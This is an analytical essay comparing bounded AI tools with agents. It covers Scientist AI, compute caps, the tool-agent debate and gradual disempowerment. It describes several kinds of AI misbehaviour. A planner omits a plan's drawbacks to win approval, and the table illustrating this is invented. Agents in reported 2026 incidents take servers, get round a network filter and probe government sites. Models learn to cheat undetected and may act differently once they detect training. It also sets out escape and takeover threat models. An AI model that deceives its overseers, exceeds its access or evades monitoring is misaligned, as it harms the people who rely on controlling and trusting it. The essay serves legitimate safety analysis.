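Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" proposal would make honesty the basis of safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described a system that models the world and answers questions but has no aims of its own. To reduce the chance of aims emerging, they suggested a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world. They also suggested asking only counterfactual questions, such as what traffic would be like if nobody acted on the forecast.

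In its *Recherche*, LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, divides agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. It wants to limit the means and the goals while increasing the intelligence.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for Scientist AI. It traces unwanted goals to two features of current training, both of which Scientist AI changes. Models learn to imitate human text, which is full of human drives, and developers then reward them for answers that people like.

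The system first relabels its training text. When a web page states that a road is closed, the system records the source and date of the claim, and separately estimates the probability that the road is closed. It can then use human writing as evidence without learning to imitate the writers. It also records an instruction planted in a web page as something somebody wrote, so it should be less likely to follow that instruction as a command.

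A component called the Predictor learns to estimate these probabilities from a fixed dataset. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Suppose a model forecasts that a customer will stop ordering from the delivery firm, so the firm neglects the customer, who then leaves. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true after release, it would reward this one, and over many rounds it could produce a model that makes its forecasts come true. Under the proposed rule, developers can include the customer's departure as an ordinary fact in the data for a later training run, but nobody may use it to select the present model.

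Separate code, which people can inspect, determines how the system uses the predictions. Before releasing an answer, this code uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the odds would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, their natural logarithm would increase by about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 for that increase would withhold the answer.

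This guardrail would fail if the Predictor itself underestimated harm, so Bengio and colleagues tried to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Their theorem is

*chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.*

If we group all the possible Predictors at the start of training by the size of their errors, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

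The mathematics is simple if we accept that *C* has a limit, but the argument depends on *C* and *R* both being small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards causing harm, and *R* to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and to harm 100 users it would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

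They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small only because it treats the errors as independent. If one flaw, such as a general tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, caused all 10,000 errors and appeared in one Predictor in a million, the share would be at least 10⁻⁶. The paper replies, as a plausible argument rather than a proof, that even a hidden goal inside the Predictor would have to produce a rare and costly pattern of errors. It suggests searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar levels of error. Such a search could refute the claim that *R* is small if it found many, but it could not establish the claim.

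Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to prevent harms such as a system copying its weights to an outside server or accumulating money or computing power. Their safety claim rests mainly on limiting what may change the weights during training, which is close to the bound on self-change. The inspectable code provides the bound on action. In return, developers give up training that rewards a system for results in the world, so the route planner could not learn by being rewarded whenever the vans arrived on time. The guardrail will also withhold some answers. The paper assumes that this is the cautious choice, which might not be true for a doctor in an emergency.

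The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that use the Predictor as a component. Such an agent could have a bank account and an internet connection even if its Predictor had no goals. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, Bengio believes that developers can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Doing so would require a further safety case.

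### What LawZero had produced by late 2026

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that it had about 40 staff in July 2026 and no settled view of what its eventual product would be. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

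The July safety case specifies what the relabelling of text must achieve but gives no completed algorithm for it and leaves the main empirical tests to future work. In one of LawZero's published experiments on existing language models, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence it was. Models with between 8 billion and 32 billion weights could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance resembled a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently in use. The experiment didn't test whether a Scientist AI would be honest.

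LawZero intends its first product to be a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high. A bounded predictor would then enforce one of the agent's limits, which could be useful even if most developers kept building agents. But it would have to judge the actions of systems that might be more capable than it is. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the technical case and fear that Scientist AI could arrive too late, because leading models are improving so quickly and cost so much to match.

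### A ceiling on computing power

None of these designs stops somebody else from building an unrestricted agent. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has proposed rules that would apply to everyone. In *Close the Gates* (2023), he argued that people should choose not to build general-purpose AI that surpasses them, starting with hard national and international limits on the computing power used to train and run models.

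Aguirre's later essay, *Keep the Future Human*, treats artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A driverless car can be highly autonomous, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be superhuman at its task, but neither has all three. Aguirre wants developers to avoid the full combination until they can guarantee that it is secure, and to build what he calls Tool AI in the meantime. His category is broader than Karnofsky's because it can include narrow systems that act on their own.

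Computing power is useful for regulation because authorities can measure it more easily than autonomy or intelligence. Aguirre proposes that they track it in a standard way and enforce caps on it through both law and hardware. A cap on the computing power used to train a model limits how capable it becomes, and a cap on the computing power used to run it limits how much work it can do at once.

Developers might try to get around a training cap by dividing the work between models, so Aguirre proposes counting every computation that could have changed a model's output, including those that prepared its data. Suppose a developer uses 90 units of computing power to train one model, has it write training material, and then uses 10 units to train a second model on that material. The second model's total is at least 100 units. The count goes back through earlier computations and stops only where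 a person has significantly changed the input.

The proposal depends on its cap on resources, which applies first to developers but could also restrain an agent that had already obtained money. If the hardware enforced the cap, an agent that rented or stole servers would face the same limit as its developer, but if only the law enforced it, the limit would depend on whether the owners of those servers complied. Aguirre's cap does not by itself turn an agent into a tool, since a small agent below the limit could still have a payment account and a reason to use it. He therefore also proposes strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine the three properties, which would give companies a financial reason to leave one out.

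Aguirre would give up more capability than anyone else discussed here. He would hold AI's general capability at roughly the human level, whereas Karnofsky hoped for tools far more intelligent than humans. Aguirre argues that Tool AI could still provide almost everything people want and support an enormous industry, with companies making smaller systems better and more specialised. It is hard to check in advance how much people would miss out on, because nobody knows which medicines or scientific discoveries would need a more capable general system. The caps would also have to apply in every country with enough advanced chips, or a developer could train its agent in a country without caps.

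## The case that useful tools do not stay bounded

Every proposal for a bounded tool relies on people to keep the bounds in place once the tool is useful. Critics doubt that people would, because agents are worth more money than bounded tools. Some also doubt that the bounds would help much even if kept, since a capable system can affect the world through the people who follow its advice.

### Acting through Alice

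One example in Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky's critique is a planning system that prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The users can't even check for themselves that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. They can refuse to make it, but if they go ahead, they are relying on the system's prediction of what it will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) develop this point in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book on superhuman AI. They imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom people hope to get new technology. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand, so in effect the AI acts through her. The argument doesn't require the AI to manipulate her, which is a separate danger. An AI buried under metres of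 concrete would be "safe, but useless", and any output that makes it useful also gives it a way to affect the world.

Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example of a tool, already does this on a small scale. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that the many drivers following such a program's directions change the traffic, and that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere accuse navigation programs of making it worse. Drivers can't see this combined effect even if they understand every turn they are told to make.

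The strength of the Alice argument depends on how easily people can check an answer. A dispatcher can compare a route with the delivery windows in a few minutes, however long the planner took to find it. A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. In these cases, human approval is a real barrier. Long plans are harder to check. Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps, three of them harmful, and people have time to examine 500 chosen at random. They have about a 14% chance of finding at least one harmful step. If the harm comes only from a combination of steps that are harmless separately, examining single steps won't reveal it.

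Yudkowsky and Soares therefore go too far when they say that any useful channel gives up safety, since a route or a proof can be both useful and checkable. Their argument is much stronger for the inventions they have in mind, which people would understand no better than a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick them. But the argument then depends on the AI's incentive to deceive as well as on how hard the invention is to understand. A tool with no aims of its own might give Alice a disastrous plan by mistake, but it would have no reason to hide the mistake from her.

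### Why the best plan may include the planner

Alice can also stop halfway through a plan. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on oracles, accepted that this is a real difference between tools and agents. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he imagined a plan to kill a list of people one by one. An agent could start at once, but people following the plan would become suspicious after the first two deaths and abandon it. The plan would then fail, so a good planner wouldn't propose it. Armstrong worried about the remaining plans, which people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late.

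Such plans can use the AI itself as a resource. Suppose the delivery firm asks its planner how to get more parcels delivered on time, using anything the firm owns. Currently, 85% arrive on time. Better routes would raise this to 90%, but letting the planner redirect vans and hire drivers by itself would raise it to 98%, because it could respond to delays in seconds. A planner that ranks plans by their results will rank the plan that puts it in charge of the fleet first, even if it has no desire for freedom. Armstrong expected a highly capable tool's best plans to include building an agent with suitable aims, or hacking the tool out of its restrictions. If developers prevented this, he expected the tool to favour plans that kept people coming back to it for advice.

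This argument assumes an open-ended search. If the firm asks only for the best order for visiting forty addresses, every candidate is an order of addresses, and none gives the planner control of the vans. The argument also assumes that the planner has enough information about its surroundings to include itself in a plan. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a system that would receive only some axioms and a statement to prove, and would reset after each problem. It could plan brilliantly without any information about people who could release it. Another commenter replied that such a system could do little outside mathematics, and that giving it detailed information about the Earth and humans could make it very dangerous.

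The firm could instead tell the planner to exclude any plan that widens the planner's own bounds. The best remaining plan might then be to hire a contractor whose software runs the fleet on the planner's hourly advice. This follows the wording of the rule but has almost the same effect as the excluded plan. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2012, writing that an instruction to only make suggestions is still just English, which a programmer has to turn into an exact specification.

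Language models have made this complaint less convincing, because they usually understand what people mean. In 2017, Soares used the example of a robot told to fill a cauldron to show how hard it is to specify even a simple goal safely. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), a forum post about how the early predictions had fared, expected that a robot controlled by a language model would soon be able to fill the cauldron without flooding the room, and would stop if asked. A model with that much common sense would probably also see that hiring the contractor defeats the purpose of the firm's rule. But it might understand the rule and still not follow it, and the commenter agreed that worries about deception and power-seeking remained.

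Even if the planner proposes running the fleet, the dispatcher can read the proposal and refuse. The danger is greater if the planner has a reason to describe the proposal misleadingly. Commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about whether it would have one. One argued that a planner must take its operators' reactions into account, because a plan they reject achieves nothing. Another answered that a tool only reports which plans would score highest if somebody carried them out, and isn't trying to achieve anything by reporting them.

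The two kinds of score can favour different outputs. In this made-up example, on-time deliveries stay at 85% if the firm rejects the plan:

| What the planner prints | On-time deliveries if the firm agrees | Chance that the firm agrees | Expected on-time deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better routes, fully described | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Planner runs the fleet, fully described | 98% | 20% | 87.6% |
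| Planner runs the fleet, drawbacks left out | 98% | 80% | 95.4% |

Karnofsky's tool would rank each plan by what would happen if the firm agreed to it. It would put running the fleet first, but leaving out the drawbacks would not improve that plan's score. A planner that maximised expected deliveries would do best by hiding the drawbacks, because the firm would then be more likely to agree. Developers who reward answers for winning people's approval may unintentionally push a model towards scoring plans as this planner does. This is one reason Scientist AI's training excludes rewards based on the effects of its predictions.

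Armstrong saw no easy way to guarantee honest descriptions of a tool's plans. People can't just choose the best summary from a list, because they don't know what is missing from each one. They could train the tool on small problems with known outcomes, but it might describe a plan for the whole world less accurately. He concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent, and he preferred an oracle. That conclusion is too pessimistic for a planner with a narrow question and a fixed set of possible answers.

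### What an agent gains by acting

Branwen argues that even a tool that is truly bounded will lose in competition with agents, because agents are better at getting things done and at learning.

His argument about getting things done starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it becomes faster. If a human accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Suppose the delivery planner needs one minute to produce a route and the dispatcher needs nine to check it. An instant planner would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, but removing the dispatcher would cut it to one. As the program gets faster, the human takes up a larger share of the total time, so the firm has more to gain by removing the human.

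People who work with an AI tool may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Branwen writes that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. He also describes how people who rely on a program lose their skills and become less able to catch its errors. But removing people also carries risk, and he mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before its staff could find the fault in its automated system.

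Branwen argues that an agent has an advantage in learning because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a van can't climb a certain hill if its load exceeds some limit between 0 and 1,000 kilograms. An agent that chooses the loads can start with 500, see whether the van gets up, and halve the range each time, which finds the limit to within a kilogram in ten trials. A tool that has only records of random past loads would need about a thousand of them for the same precision. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, learned first from records of human games. Branwen says playing against itself then raised it from professional to superhuman level.

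This doesn't show that a system needs loose bounds to learn well. Many of Branwen's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which parts of an image to examine closely or how long to work on a difficult question. A system can make these choices with no internet connection and a fixed budget. AlphaGo improved by playing on a simulated board, which its developers could have run on a computer cut off from the internet. The learning argument is stronger for work such as chemistry or sales, where nobody has a simulator accurate enough to replace real experience.

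Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can match any tool. An agent can choose not to act, so if it has enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as the tool in every case. The proof covers only performance, but a buyer also has to consider what the agent might do wrong and who would pay for the damage, and could reasonably prefer a slower tool.

### From chat systems to agents

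The argument about competition is the easiest of the three to compare with events. In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI [artificial general intelligence] will work". Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without waiting for a human. For example, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a computer reallocates its own memory. He thought that getting human advice usually takes too much effort or adds too little to be worthwhile.

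The first general AI systems with a mass audience were chatbots such as ChatGPT, released in November 2022, which answered questions and left people to act. One commenter on the 2023 forum post credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing them, but thought Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were already turning the models into agents as fast as they could. In April 2025, OpenAI released models that could independently search the web, run code and analyse files within a single task, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini AI models that think with images*.

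Karnofsky was therefore roughly right that tools would come first, and Branwen that they would lead to agents. But a chatbot doesn't display a ranked list of plans with their scores, as Karnofsky's tool would, and its breadth is surprising if general ability requires as much agency as Branwen suggested. The move to agents is a poor guide to how far companies have loosened the bounds on their systems, because "agent" can describe both a program that can only file expense claims and one with a bank account.

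### Putting a bound back

Developers can also tighten a bound they have loosened, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident in July, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release.

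OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got round a network filter. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model), according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model.

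That pause has ended. OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, in a statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so OpenAI kept tighter limits on network access after the pause. It had already said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

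The pauses did not keep OpenAI's new models off the market for long. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety criteria, but released two newer models for professional use on 17 November. In early December, OpenAI agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses through a coding product owned by SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). A leading developer can evidently restore a bound for 11 days and stay in business, but the pause gives little evidence about whether it would accept the same bound for years while its rivals did not.

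### What rules could change

People who favour tools can reply that commercial pressure depends on policy. Drug companies could sell their products sooner without clinical trials, but the law requires trials, so no company gains an advantage by skipping them. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers and caps on computing power, which would work in a similar way. Branwen grants that regulation "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain.

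This is a good answer to the argument about competition, provided the rules cover all serious competitors and require more than a human clicking "approve". Branwen notes that the US military insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones, yet by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. International rivalry makes this harder. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, but Condon quotes President Trump saying that the US won't be "putting on brakes" because it is ahead of China.

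Rules would help less with Alice's problem. A regulator could require independent tests before anyone takes a drug that an AI designed, and could forbid companies from acting on plans that nobody can explain. But it couldn't make those plans understandable. A strict ban would also mean giving up many of the inventions people want superhuman AI for.

Rules do the least to address Armstrong's argument because it is mostly about design. The law could require developers to give planners narrow questions and exclude plans that expand the planner's own role. But it can't change which plan scores highest, and an inspector reading the planner's summary would struggle as much as the dispatcher to notice what the planner had left out.

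## The case that the difference is one of degree

Defenders and critics of bounded tools disagree about whether people can keep a useful AI system within limits, but both consider those limits very important. Other writers think the distinction between tools and agents is the wrong thing to focus on. They expect agents to make familiar dangers such as hacking, fraud and careless engineering faster and cheaper. They also point out that people can do great harm with software that never acts on its own.

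### Capability and power

The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, much as they have with earlier technologies. The word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

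Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, or how well it performs tasks, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. They describe two steps towards catastrophe: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They say that people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step and so concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising, but want to prevent it from giving AI systems more power.

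Suppose the delivery firm buys a new model that plans routes far better than the old one. The planner is more capable, but it has gained little power if it still has one minute, £50 a day and no access to the payroll. The argument about instrumental goals is an objection to this, because a capable enough planner might turn its £50 into much more. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the firm has AI as well. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, although they accept that machines win where speed is decisive, as in chess.

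They also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their optimism about control depends partly on the prediction about persuasion, since a planner that could persuade the dispatcher to do anything would gain power through the dispatcher.

*Set Sail For Fail?*, an older essay on AI risk, illustrates how much an AI's surroundings matter. In its example, a small data centre running a superhuman AI in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, but the same AI would be dangerous in a society where people do much of their business online and can rent computing power almost anonymously. The essay calls oracles "a lesser problem" than agents but adds that people could turn an oracle into an agent fairly easily. If so, how easily a stranger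 can rent a server may matter more than whether a particular product is a tool.

With Karnofsky's tool, a human approves every action. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an extreme form of control. Like Branwen, they doubt that it would survive competition, and they prefer methods that security and safety engineers already use. The delivery firm could give the planner only the passwords its task needs, which engineers call least privilege. It could also make every booking reversible for an hour and have a simple program halt the planner if spending jumps. These measures help with any planner that can act, however much freedom it has.

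Companies would need a reason to take such precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that poorly controlled AI will be too unreliable to make business sense, and that regulation will add pressure where the market doesn't supply enough. Their best example is self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. They also give the less encouraging example of social media companies, which arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms. Neither customers nor regulators did much about it, partly because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. An agent running on rented servers could present the same difficulty, since its victims might not know whose agent it was.

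Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread over decades, which would give society time to adapt. They compare it to electricity, which took nearly 40 years to raise factory productivity noticeably because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that organisations adopt technology slowly and that test scores can exaggerate how useful AI is, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The argument from slow adoption is also incomplete for agents, because slow adoption limits only the harm from widespread use. An agent in a developer's laboratory can do damage before it has any customers.

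### What they changed after the summer of 2026

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking part in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities would develop, so the speed of progress in hacking surprised them.

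They still regard the incidents as "primarily a security story". Like the security specialists who blame poor test set-ups, they think OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and they say known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they consider controlling agents an unsolved problem that companies can't fix simply by applying 30-year-old security techniques, and they think control will keep up with capability only if companies invest in it. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

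Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that a rogue agent's unlimited range of possible actions makes it catastrophic in itself. They prefer to identify particular risks and build defences against each. They rank cyberattacks among the most urgent because agents can carry them out autonomously. This concession matters more than they suggest, because an agent can also use the computers it hijacks for computing power. Better computer security would still help, as they argue, but defenders might face an attacker whose resources keep growing.

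They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", roughly that warnings will come before disasters. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, draws nearly the opposite lesson in his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and didn't aim for complete control. He also says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right about that, further training could remove the clumsiness that exposed these agents. The next warning might then be harder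 to see, and a single early warning is not enough to support the continuity hypothesis.

### Damage without autonomy

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, takes a stronger position, arguing that "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from apocalyptic claims. They have found that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They worry most about governments, criminals and other groups using AI to do harm, and they think the debate about misaligned agents has distracted from this.

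The essay explains the Hugging Face attack as learned behaviour. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the agents used the same tactics when they faced impossible tasks in a badly secured sandbox. This plausibly explains where the tactics came from, but it isn't very reassuring. The AI that kept collecting useless keys didn't need a will of its own to do so, and an agent that has learned in the same way to take servers will take them whether or not it "wants" anything.

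Breakthrough Journal also describes every prominent incident as a test of a model's limits, like a test flight. A minor counterexample is the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's e-mail while she was using it for ordinary work.

The claim that software without autonomy can be dangerous is much stronger. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for new medicines, reported that their molecule generator proposed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours when they set it to look for toxic compounds instead. The danger came from what its users asked it to find. The generator was a tool in the strictest sense and did not need to gather resources or escape containment.

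But the 40,000 candidates were only predictions. Someone would still have had to make a compound and test whether the prediction was right, and the list gives little idea of how hard that would be.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how much AI advice helps people with practical laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not language models. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The models could only give advice, so people had to do all the laboratory work themselves.

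The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without language models (6.6%). This doesn't show that the models were useless, because with so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a further analysis. They estimated that a language model makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 out of 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 142 would succeed with a model's help, with an interval from 74 to 262. The models might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

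Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most specialist knowledge, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without.

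The trial ended in August 2025, so it can't show how much help the models of late 2026 would give. It also tested novices, who may not notice a bad answer, and its results don't show how much a model would help an experienced chemist who has a list of candidate compounds. The trial didn't require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

The result fits the distinction between capability and power. Language models scored well on written biology tests but did not give novices much more power in a laboratory. The result also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view about where to put defences against misuse. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive e-mail lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so e-mail filters protect people better than restrictions on the model. For biological weapons, they would concentrate defences on the stages where people buy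 and screen materials.

In a laboratory, an agent would face the same practical difficulties as a tool, because it would also need somebody to do the physical work. It could hire that person, which a tool can't, but hiring somebody doesn't make them skilled. The gap between tool and agent is therefore probably narrower in biology than in hacking, where an agent can carry out every step itself.

### When no system leaves its bounds

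Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. Economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced most human work, that dependence would disappear, and people would have less money and bargaining power to steer with.

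Suppose ten delivery firms compete in a town. One replaces its dispatchers, and later its managers, with agents that follow every instruction and never exceed their budgets. It can then lower its prices, so the other nine must copy it or close. The same happens in other industries. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. If that share fell to 10% in the town, workers would receive £10 of every £100 produced instead of £60, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want unless somebody passed the rest on to them. The council would come to depend on taxes from the firms instead of residents, and the firms could use their profits to oppose any rule that slowed the change.

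Kulveit and colleagues say that people might stay comfortable while losing almost all influence over what the economy produces or, in a more severe outcome, be unable to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

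Containment gives no protection in this scenario, because no system is trying to escape. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a danger that no single agent or event causes. It concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

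This is a good argument against treating breakouts as the only danger, but it only partly supports the view that tools and agents differ in degree. The firms in the example let agents make decisions that people used to make, which removes the bound on action. If a person still had to understand and approve each decision, the firms would still need people. Karnofsky's tools might therefore slow the process, at least until approval became a formality.

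Kulveit and colleagues also don't regard AI as a normal technology. They argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks, whereas AI could replace human thinking in nearly all tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new work, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and supervising AI systems. Both groups think it is a mistake to concentrate on AI escaping containment, but they disagree about whether existing institutions will cope.

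*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because if workers in the town can't afford deliveries, the firms lose revenue that would have paid for better agents. Kulveit and colleagues describe a later stage in which most economic activity serves AI operations and no longer needs human customers, but falling demand or political unrest could interrupt the process before then.

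### Stopping the person

People who see a difference in kind can reply that a harmful tool needs a person who keeps using it, so stopping that person stops the harm. Suppose a fraudster has a chatbot write 500 scam letters a day and mails them. If the police arrest the fraudster after ten days, the total stops at 5,000. Suppose instead that an agent sends the letters itself, pays for its servers with the proceeds and keeps copies on machines that nobody has found. Arresting the fraudster would not reduce the number of letters. One of Christiano's lectures discusses why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds.

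The reply works well for fraud, where each new harm requires further effort, but not for harm that continues without the person. A virus will keep spreading after the police have arrested the person who released it and switched off the computer. A published list of toxic compounds remains available to others. In these cases, stopping the user helps only before the first release, and with many potential users it would have to succeed every time. If the police had a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attackers, there would still be about a 63% chance that at least one got through.

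Gradual disempowerment raises a different problem, because the people using the systems are ordinary managers and officials acting legally. Stopping one delivery firm would only send its customers to the other nine. A general rule could stop them all, but the firms would put pressure on the people making it.

The reply also treats sovereign agents, rather than all agents, as different in kind from tools. Most agents are still on the "leash" that Rob T. Lee described, so closing an account stops them just as it stops a chatbot. By this reasoning, an agent that still depends on a company's credit card belongs with the tools.

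## Does a fixed amount of computing power limit what a system can do?

Rob T. Lee's "leash" on AI agents and Aguirre's proposed cap both limit computing power, on the assumption that this limits what a system can do. A given amount of hardware does limit ability at any one moment, but better software lets the same hardware do more, and AI systems now do some of the work of improving software.

### What an answer costs

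A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are usually a little shorter than a word. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight in the model. Suppose the delivery firm's planner has 10 billion weights and runs on a machine that can do 10¹⁴ operations a second. A token then takes 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the machine can produce at most 300,000 tokens in the planner's one minute each morning. The planner can use them for one long chain of reasoning or many short attempts, but it can't exceed the total.

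Training takes far more computation than running a model, about six operations per weight for each token of training text. Training a model of the planner's size on 200 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²² operations and keep the firm's machine busy for nearly four years, so hardware that runs the planner easily is much too slow to train a replacement from scratch.

### Getting more from the same machine

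Better methods can achieve what extra hardware can't. If the planner checked every possible order of forty addresses, a machine 41 times as fast could handle only one more address in the same time. A method published in 1962 instead builds the best route from the best routes through smaller groups of addresses. It needs a lot of memory but only about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, compared with 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders to check.

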